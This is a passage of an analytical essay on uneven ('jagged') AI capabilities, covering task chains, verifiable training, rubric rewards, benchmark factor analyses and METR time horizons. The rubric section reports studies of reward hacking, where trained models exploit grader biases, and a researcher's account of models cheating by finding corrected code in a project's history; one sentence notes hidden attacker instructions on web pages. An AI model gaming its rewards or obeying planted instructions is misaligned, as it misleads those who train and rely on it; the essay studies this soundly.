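Mollick objects that exceptions can matter a great deal because work is a chain of tasks. He writes that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and AI does nine of them with 99% reliability but the tenth with only 20%. It finishes the job about 18% of the time. Perfecting the first nine steps would raise this only to 20%, whereas raising the tenth to 90% reliability would bring it to 82%.

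His real example is a project in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. They did in two days what would normally take one person about 12 years. The model screened over 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors but were enough to prevent full automation.

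The obvious reply is to let a person do those parts, and the Cochrane project shows how well this can work. Coey describes an economic model in which output is the product of how well each task goes, and each task goes to whichever is better at it, the person or the AI:

output = max(*h*₁, *a*₁) × max(*h*₂, *a*₂) × … × max(*hₙ*, *aₙ*)

Here *h* is the person's skill at a task and *a* is the AI's. Suppose the person does each step of the ten-step job with 95% reliability. Working alone, the person finishes 60% of jobs and the AI finishes 18%. If the person does only the AI's weak step and the AI does the rest, they finish 87%.

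This works only if someone can separate the steps and knows which ones to take away from the AI. Coey notes that messy jobs may combine the tasks AI does best with those it does worst. In the Boston Consulting Group trial, some consultants followed GPT-4's wrong answer, which shows that even experienced professionals may not know when to step in. Some delays also have nothing to do with skill. A clinical trial needs patients and time, no matter how quickly AI finds a promising drug.

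Better tools can remove a weak link. AI systems used to make slides by writing code, which limited how the slides could look. Once Google had a good enough image generator, its NotebookLM program could draw each slide as a picture. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term *reverse salient* for a weakness that holds back a whole system, and says AI companies concentrate on such weaknesses. That focus could help the weakest skills catch up even if training carries over poorly from one skill to another. He expects sudden jumps as companies fix these weaknesses, but thinks each jump will expose new places where people are needed.

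Having a person do the part of a job that the AI does badly speeds up the work but leaves the AI as uneven as before. The speedup is a good answer to someone who thinks an uneven AI won't change much, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has bet that AI will do the whole job alone.

### Predictions that could be checked

If the claim about level is right, the best model's worst result relative to people should rise until it passes the chosen human mark. The jaggedness index is a poor test of this because it can stay high while AI passes people at every skill. To test Brockman's version, someone outside the AI companies could draw up a long list of computer tasks now and see how many AI can do in two years. They would first have to agree on what share of the list counts as "almost any", such as 95%.

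In Pueyo's view, skills can improve at different speeds, provided none stalls below human level. The claim that gains from training carry over widely is stricter, because it implies that models should also improve on private tasks no developer trained them for, and nearly as fast as on other tasks.

If capabilities are correlated, models that are better at mathematics should also be better at unrelated tasks. The models compared should be about the same age, since newer models tend to beat older ones at most things. Even a strong general factor in benchmark scores wouldn't show that training in one domain caused the gains in another, because developers may have trained for both. A better test would be to repeat the mathematics-only experiments on much larger models. If carry-over is general, those models should improve consistently at law, tables and following instructions.

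The prediction about dates is the easiest to get wrong. Once AI passes the average adult at one cognitive task, it should pass them at the others within a few years, and sooner if progress speeds up. If AI passed the average adult at mathematics but ten years later still couldn't learn from experience as well as they can, that would count heavily against the argument.

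## The argument that progress follows data and checkable answers

The opposing argument starts from how developers train models. A model becomes good at what its training data records, and reinforcement learning then improves it most on tasks whose answers developers can easily check. People have published huge amounts of code and mathematics, and a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. People record far less about how they calm an angry client or realise that a plan is failing, and no computer can reliably mark the result. Since cognitive tasks differ so much in available data and ease of checking, progress on them should be uneven.

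The argument holds only if training on one task does little for very different ones. If practice at mathematics improved everything equally, it wouldn't matter that mathematics has the best checkers. In the experiments on small open models, gains spread mostly to similar tasks, so the argument holds, at least for models of that size.

### Why a checkable task improves faster

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts customer addresses. The model makes 64 attempts, and a computer checks each one with *unit tests*, which run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. If three attempts pass, training makes the model more likely to write programs like those three. The tests take seconds and need no human grader, so the developer can run thousands of such problems at once. If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt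 did better than another. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026, report that developers therefore want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Someone has to read every attempt at a persuasive essay, and readers disagree. If each reader picks the more persuasive of two essays only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 readers, judging independently, for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Management decisions that take months to play out are even harder to judge. A company that closes a factory on a model's advice waits months for a single result and can't tell how much the economy contributed to it. To compare 64 attempts, the developer would need 64 similar companies.

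The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in 2025. His "verifier's law", in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
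- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong.

Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, and predicts a "jagged edge" because AI will be much smarter at verifiable tasks.

The word "proportional" implies a measurement that nobody has made. Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few results from hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Being easy to check also isn't enough for AI to solve a task. A count of stacked blocks is very easy to check, yet even the best model in *BabyVision* usually got it wrong. Someone still has to supply the training examples and consider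 the skill worth the computing time.

### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, apply the argument about data to the human mind. Text and images record what people did, but seldom the thinking that led them to do it. The title refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, much as astronomers infer unseen matter from its gravity. The paper, first posted in March 2026, names six areas that it says both training data and benchmarks neglect:

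- Metacognition, such as knowing what one can't do and noticing when a task is going wrong.
- Cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that has stopped working.
- Lifelong learning, which means picking up new skills without losing old ones.
- Abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation.
- Social and common-sense reasoning, from guessing what someone else believes to knowing what happens when a cup is pushed off a table.
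- Emotional intelligence, which includes recognising feelings and responding suitably.

To illustrate a lack of metacognition, the researchers asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to build a web app with three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models competently coded a board with movable pieces, but often put impossible positions on it. The app already used a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Even after repeated feedback, the coding agent Claude Code kept its failing approach and never used the library to check the positions.

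The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to classify 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each benchmark was classified by the highest tier it tests in an existing list of cognitive functions, which has three tiers ranging from functions AI has mastered to those AI research has "rarely explored". Only two benchmarks clearly reached the rarely explored tier: ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests cooperation with customers who need support. A similar survey of 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets found that they mostly covered vision and language.

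The benchmark survey is reasonable evidence of what companies choose to advertise, but it is partly circular, because a tier made up of rarely explored functions will have few benchmarks. The list also counts visual perception as mastered, which is hard to reconcile with *BabyVision* and *KidVis*. More importantly, nobody counted how often these six functions appear in the text that models learn from. Their absence from training data is inferred from the same failures it is supposed to explain. The gap in brain imaging can't be the cause, since developers train language models mainly on text and images, not brain scans.

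Mineault and colleagues want to train models on the thinking as well as the result. They propose three kinds of data:

- Hidden mental variables, which researchers would estimate by fitting models of human thought to large behavioural experiments.
- Traces of the process, such as eye movements or recordings of people thinking aloud.
- Brain activity that researchers record while people do the tasks.

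Their first milestone is about 500 hours of well-labelled data, perhaps from people playing games such as chess or Diplomacy. In small studies, tuning models on brain data improved some of the models' results, but the researchers leave open whether the method can supply the missing abilities.

### Context, adversaries and physical work

Toner also expects jaggedness to last. Verification is one of her reasons, and another is that some jobs depend on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste code into the *context window*, the text a model can take in at once. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward websites, has to know which guidance documents are out of date, and needs good relationships with the people who approve exceptions. Toner suspects that a model built to do this work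 at Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for the next institution.

Some settings also contain people who want the AI to fail. A research group can use a model among colleagues who all want it to work, but an agent on the open web may read instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page, and a military system faces an enemy with good reason to look for similar tricks. Finally, much supposedly cognitive work relies on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds equipment by trial and error, and used to have a senior colleague who could have advised him over a video call. Because the colleague could give that advice remotely, it counts as a cognitive task under a common definition. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of tinkering in a laboratory could give equally good advice.

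Some of these obstacles are separate from the model's ability. A brilliant new employee would also be slow at Georgetown's grants in the first month. Missing context and hostile users can delay the use of AI in a job even after AI has the underlying skills, so they matter more for forecasts of employment than for forecasts of test scores.

### Buying data for weak areas

AI companies know many of their models' weaknesses and can pay to fix them. They buy *training environments*, simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade them. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Their contacts mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according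 to a 2025 news report they cite.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to training after pre-training, because the two models share the same base. It describes how a developer might teach a model to make good slides by buying a copy of PowerPoint, along with grading criteria from management consultants and designers.

When answers can only be checked by expert judgement, AI companies hire experts. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports a claim by the head of Mercor, which supplies such experts, that AI companies want three to four times as many as it can provide. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the hourly rates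 suggest that demand is real.

This spending fills gaps unevenly. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies favour work that is valuable and quantifiable, such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases. A thousand tasks at $2,000 each and a $300,000 replica would cost $2.3 million, which is cheap for a skill that millions of office workers use but far too much for one university's grant system. Poor quality also limits what the spending achieves. A researcher complained that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful, and others described models that cheated, for instance by finding the corrected code in a project's later history.

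### Grading without a single right answer

For tasks with no answer key, a developer can write a *rubric*, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as an explicit set of criteria for judging a model's output. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the share it meets becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a research team at the data company Scale AI calculates one version as

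reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a medical answer should name the likely cause (weight 1.0), tell the patient when to see a doctor (0.7) and explain a technical term (0.3). An answer that omits the advice about seeing a doctor gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

The team had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and trained a small model on medicine and science. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the formula. Compared with a model trained on simple marks out of ten, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

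A further experiment on HealthBench separated the effect of the rubric from that of a good reference answer. Simple marks led to a score of 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and a rubric written without one did about as well, at 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer reached 35.9%. Rubrics can clearly help, but they work best when someone already has a good answer. The 31% may also partly reflect the trained model learning what its grader scores highly, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers both during training and on HealthBench.

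*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise slows learning but tends to cancel out over many attempts. A bias, such as higher scores for longer answers, pushes training in the same direction on every attempt, so the score can rise while quality falls. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well.

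*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, measures how serious the problem is. The researchers trained small models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as grader, then had three leading models check the grading. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

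Better grading did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the better grader on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. Listing every way an answer could mislead or bore a reader is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The research paper that Mollick got from Fable 5.2 was also too long, though nothing shows that rubrics caused this.

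The three judges are also AI models and may share blind spots, and the trained models were small. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to fix defects in rubrics before training. It also describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. For now, rubrics allow training on medicine and science questions with no single right answer, but models trained with them learn completeness far better than restraint.

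### Weak areas that caught up

Some abilities that critics said models lacked have since improved a great deal. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence that models lack cognitive flexibility, but by October 2026 the best models had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. This is consistent with the verification argument, because a computer can check the puzzles instantly. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that current training provides almost no signal for flexibility, unless the models learned to solve puzzles without becoming more flexible elsewhere.

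Long coding tasks are another example. On METR's measure, the length of task that models complete half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mineault and colleagues argue that models improved by making fewer errors at each step, and got no better at recovering from them. Their evidence is the ratio of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time to the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, this ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. For models since GPT-4 the ratio has stayed near 0.2, while for people it is about 0.04, perhaps because people notice their mistakes and recover.

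This may matter little, judging by the same figures. The human ratio comes from data in which people completed about half of 90-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour ones, whereas Mythos completed half of the 16-hour ones. If both curves keep their fitted shape, Mythos stays ahead until tasks take about 230 hours, and at that length both succeed less than 2% of the time. Extending the curves that far is speculative, and coding is unusually easy to check, but a model can still lack a human-like ability and beat people at the task.

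### A gap that moves

The premises support a moving gap much better than a permanent one. They imply that a skill will arrive late if it lacks data and easy checks, but people can create both. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good tests do the same for code. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that AI checking will spread from proofs and programs to other knowledge work as models get better at judging correctness. If so, better checking will make new skills trainable. Toner's argument also concerns the order and timing of progress, not a permanent limit.

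An AI model can improve everywhere and still be just as uneven in relative terms. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, doubling the number of pylons cuts them to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every crossing safer, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer spans. Gans's model is theoretical and assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly. Developers would make the bridge more even if they put new pylons in the longest spans, but might not if they put them where customers pay most.

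A permanent gap would require a task for which nobody could collect data or build a check, and to which skills learned elsewhere did not carry over. The best candidates are decisions whose results take years to appear. But people become good managers after seeing only a few such results, so slow feedback doesn't make the skill impossible to learn, though it makes it hard to confirm. A model might choose excellent ten-year strategies long before anyone could prove it, and a wager on the question couldn't be settled until then.

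## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Hundreds of AI models now have public benchmark scores, and models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others. This seems to support the argument that capabilities rise together, though companies working on every skill at once would produce much the same pattern.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

An old model and a new one often have no useful benchmark in common, because the old tests have become too easy and the new ones are too hard for anything built earlier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's overall ability, gets around this with a method from school testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

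expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the steeper the slope, the faster scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the recorded scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. It uses no information about release dates or computing power.

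The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The table applies the formula to both benchmarks.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
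|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

Each row adds ten points of ability, but between 140 and 150 the expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. The formula contains only one ability, so the larger rise on ARC-AGI does not mean that puzzle solving is improving faster. Some of the unevenness in raw scores therefore comes from how the tests are built.

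Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. They used a single number for each model's ability because it was the simplest thing to try, and they accept that it can't capture everything a model can do. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the current index uses 41 benchmarks and discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper.

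The "general" ability reflects only the skills that the chosen benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

### How closely the benchmarks agree

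Epoch AI also compared benchmarks directly, using *rank correlation*, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models, regardless of the size of the gaps between the models' scores. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its analysis.

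Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A median over many pairs is steadier than the correlation for any single pair, but the difference between 0.68 and 0.79 may still be too small to mean much.

*Principal component analysis* looks at all the benchmarks together. Imagine a chart with one axis for each benchmark and one dot for each model. The dots form a cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. In practice it is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. If *n* tests have the same spread and every pair correlates at *r*, the first component holds this share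 of the total variance:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For 15 tests that correlate at 0.73, the share is 75%. For 15 unrelated tests it is 7%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran this analysis on benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks. Half is a lot for one component, but it suggests that these benchmarks were less closely correlated than those in the ranking comparison. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the correlations look stronger than they were.

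The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better at software engineering than their overall index would predict, and worse at mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their overall level in mathematics.

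These differences between companies' models don't show whether AI as a whole improves faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch rescales its software and mathematics indices to match its general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### One deep ability, or many that companies pay for

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

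AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep world, since they were trained only to predict text from the web but beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but acknowledges that companies might buy such data even if training carried over well to other tasks.

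The distinction matters less than it seems for forecasts about popular benchmarks, because in both worlds the scores have risen together and will probably keep doing so while companies keep investing. Skills that nobody works on would improve anyway in the deep world but not in the contingent one. The two worlds also differ over what would happen if funding ended, because in a contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, every point of improvement "must be paid for".

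Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual, and has not leaked into training data, still follows the general component. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

### Comparing models of the same age

A correlation can't settle the question, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two skills are completely unrelated, but developers improve both with every release. In this invented example, differences in release date contribute a variance of 3 to the scores in each skill, and each skill's own ups and downs contribute a variance of 1. The scores share only the part that comes from the date, so their correlation is

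3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

That is slightly above Epoch's median. Among models released on the same day, the shared part disappears and the correlation is zero.

The correlation also depends on the length of the period the sample covers. If progress is steady, halving the period cuts the date's variance from 3 to 0.75, and the correlation falls to 0.43. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ.

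Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He took 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code, fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time, and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the remaining scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. He compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure comes from a different set of eight tests. By the formula above, a 90% share on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the effect of time was probably larger than he suggests, though most of the correlation remained after the adjustment.

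Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar analysis to a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts as two). He used *factor analysis*, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that tests share. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of that variation before he adjusted for release date and 59.6% afterwards. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 percentage points would support his hypothesis, so he reported the 14.9-point fall as a failure. The uncertainty matters more than the 0.1-point shortfall, because the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

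These results rule out the simplest version of the invented example, in which the correlation vanishes once date is removed. But they don't show that the deep reading is right, because models released in the same month differ in size and cost, and a small, cheap model is usually worse at everything. If size contributed a variance of 2 to the scores in each skill and variation specific to that skill contributed 1, two otherwise unrelated skills would correlate at 0.67 among models of the same date.

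*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general factor in a large collection of open models' scores was mostly a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. The remaining correlation could come from a common ability, similar training data, or more skilled developers. Only an experiment that changes one thing at a time can separate these causes, and the experiments that trained small models on mathematics alone gave mixed results.

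Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. On his five tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. But each group had only seven models. In Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, the first component explained 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. There is therefore little sign that the decline continued, though the two sets of tests are too different to compare closely.

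Krakauer's claim that there is a trade-off between models' skills is weaker still. He based it on the correlations left after removing the first component from the scores, which were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. But removing a component that weights five tests about equally forces each model's leftover scores to sum to roughly zero, so a model with a high leftover score on one test must have low ones on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off.

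### How many abilities can the scores reveal?

Studies differ widely on how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Among the earlier studies that Zhu reviews, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three (which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

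| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

The studies with more tests found more factors, since ten similar tests can't reveal eight abilities. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu used a strict rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. If only one factor passes, a second could still exist, but there are too few data to establish it.

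Zhu's other test suggests that it does. He focused on four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. He hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the remaining 11. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation on the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be chance. It also appeared on most of the academic tests, so it doesn't reflect an ability specific to office work. But it depends on the prediction method, and the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees.

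The ADeLe Team, whose 18 ability scales appeared in *Nature*, thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. It identifies abilities from differences between models, so it misses any ability that all of them have or all of them lack. If no current model can learn permanently from experience, every model will fail a test of that ability, and the analysis won't detect the gap. A new factor may then appear when a later model learns to do this, even though earlier models had lacked the ability all along.

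The team also considers it inconsistent to accept that models have only one to three underlying abilities and still call them jagged. This objection is weaker, because factor studies compare models with one another, whereas jaggedness compares models with people. In the earlier example of algebra and map reading, one factor would perfectly describe the differences between the models, even though every model is jagged.

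A strong general factor may also reflect the tests more than the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own result partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The ADeLe Team used its own scales to judge which abilities the questions in 14 benchmarks measured, then compared these with the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure. The two lists had nothing in common for nine benchmarks, including sets of questions from the LSAT and SAT admission exams, and the highest overlap was 40%. Benchmark designers rarely check this thoroughly. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

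If a law test and a chemistry test both depend heavily on careful reading, a model that reads better will improve on both, even if it has learned no law or chemistry. The correlation between the scores would be real, but it would be weak evidence that legal and chemical skill rise together.

### Adding people to the scale

Among people, the first component of a set of mental tests usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, as Krakauer notes. The shares for AI are mostly higher, but the AI studies mix models that are years apart, while most human studies compare people of similar ages. A human sample that ranged from toddlers to professors would also show a much stronger general factor. The higher shares for AI therefore may not contradict Karpathy's view that human abilities are more closely linked than AI's.

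A single ability score can't describe both people and models well. Average adults get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite, so people would have to score both above and below the same model. In September 2026, researchers published a version of the index that gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers fitted nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models, and named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version.

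| Axis | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract and visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic work | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
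| Older question answering | Below people | None |

If these dates were right, AI would pass experts on the three forecast axes within a few years, fairly close together given how uneven the starting points were. But the axes measure less than their labels suggest. The scientific axis mostly measures knowledge of facts from across a field, which is a small part of doing research. People appear to lead on the older questions only because nobody has run those benchmarks on recent models.

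The larger problem is the lack of data. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Because of this, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of four axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before. Both are reasonable, but the second slightly raises the estimated abilities where scores are missing, so it builds a little even progress into the result.

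Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence and were about to pass every human group on agentic work. The projected dates come from the other six runs and also assume that recent trends continue. Their 95% intervals are years wide. Better human baselines would narrow these intervals the most, especially for agentic work, where the human scores come from a few measurements.

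## How fast different domains improve

Percentage scores on different tests can't show which skill is improving faster. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, at least measures every domain in the same unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

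### How METR fits a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that links success to task length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks, a model completes about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds, though METR has too few very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon well.

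The two hours describe the task's difficulty, and models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This spread weakens Mineault and colleagues' argument that models haven't got better at recovering from errors, which relied on the shape of these curves. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve fitted across many tasks can't show whether a model's risk of failing changes as it works through a task or whether some tasks are just harder than others. Suppose a model always solves one kind of task and never solves another. If the second kind is more common among long tasks, success will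 fall with length even if time spent working has no effect on the model's chances. Researchers need repeated runs of the same tasks to tell the two explanations apart.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured speed. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A difference of a month between two domains' doubling times may therefore mean very little. The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

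### Nine benchmarks in 2025

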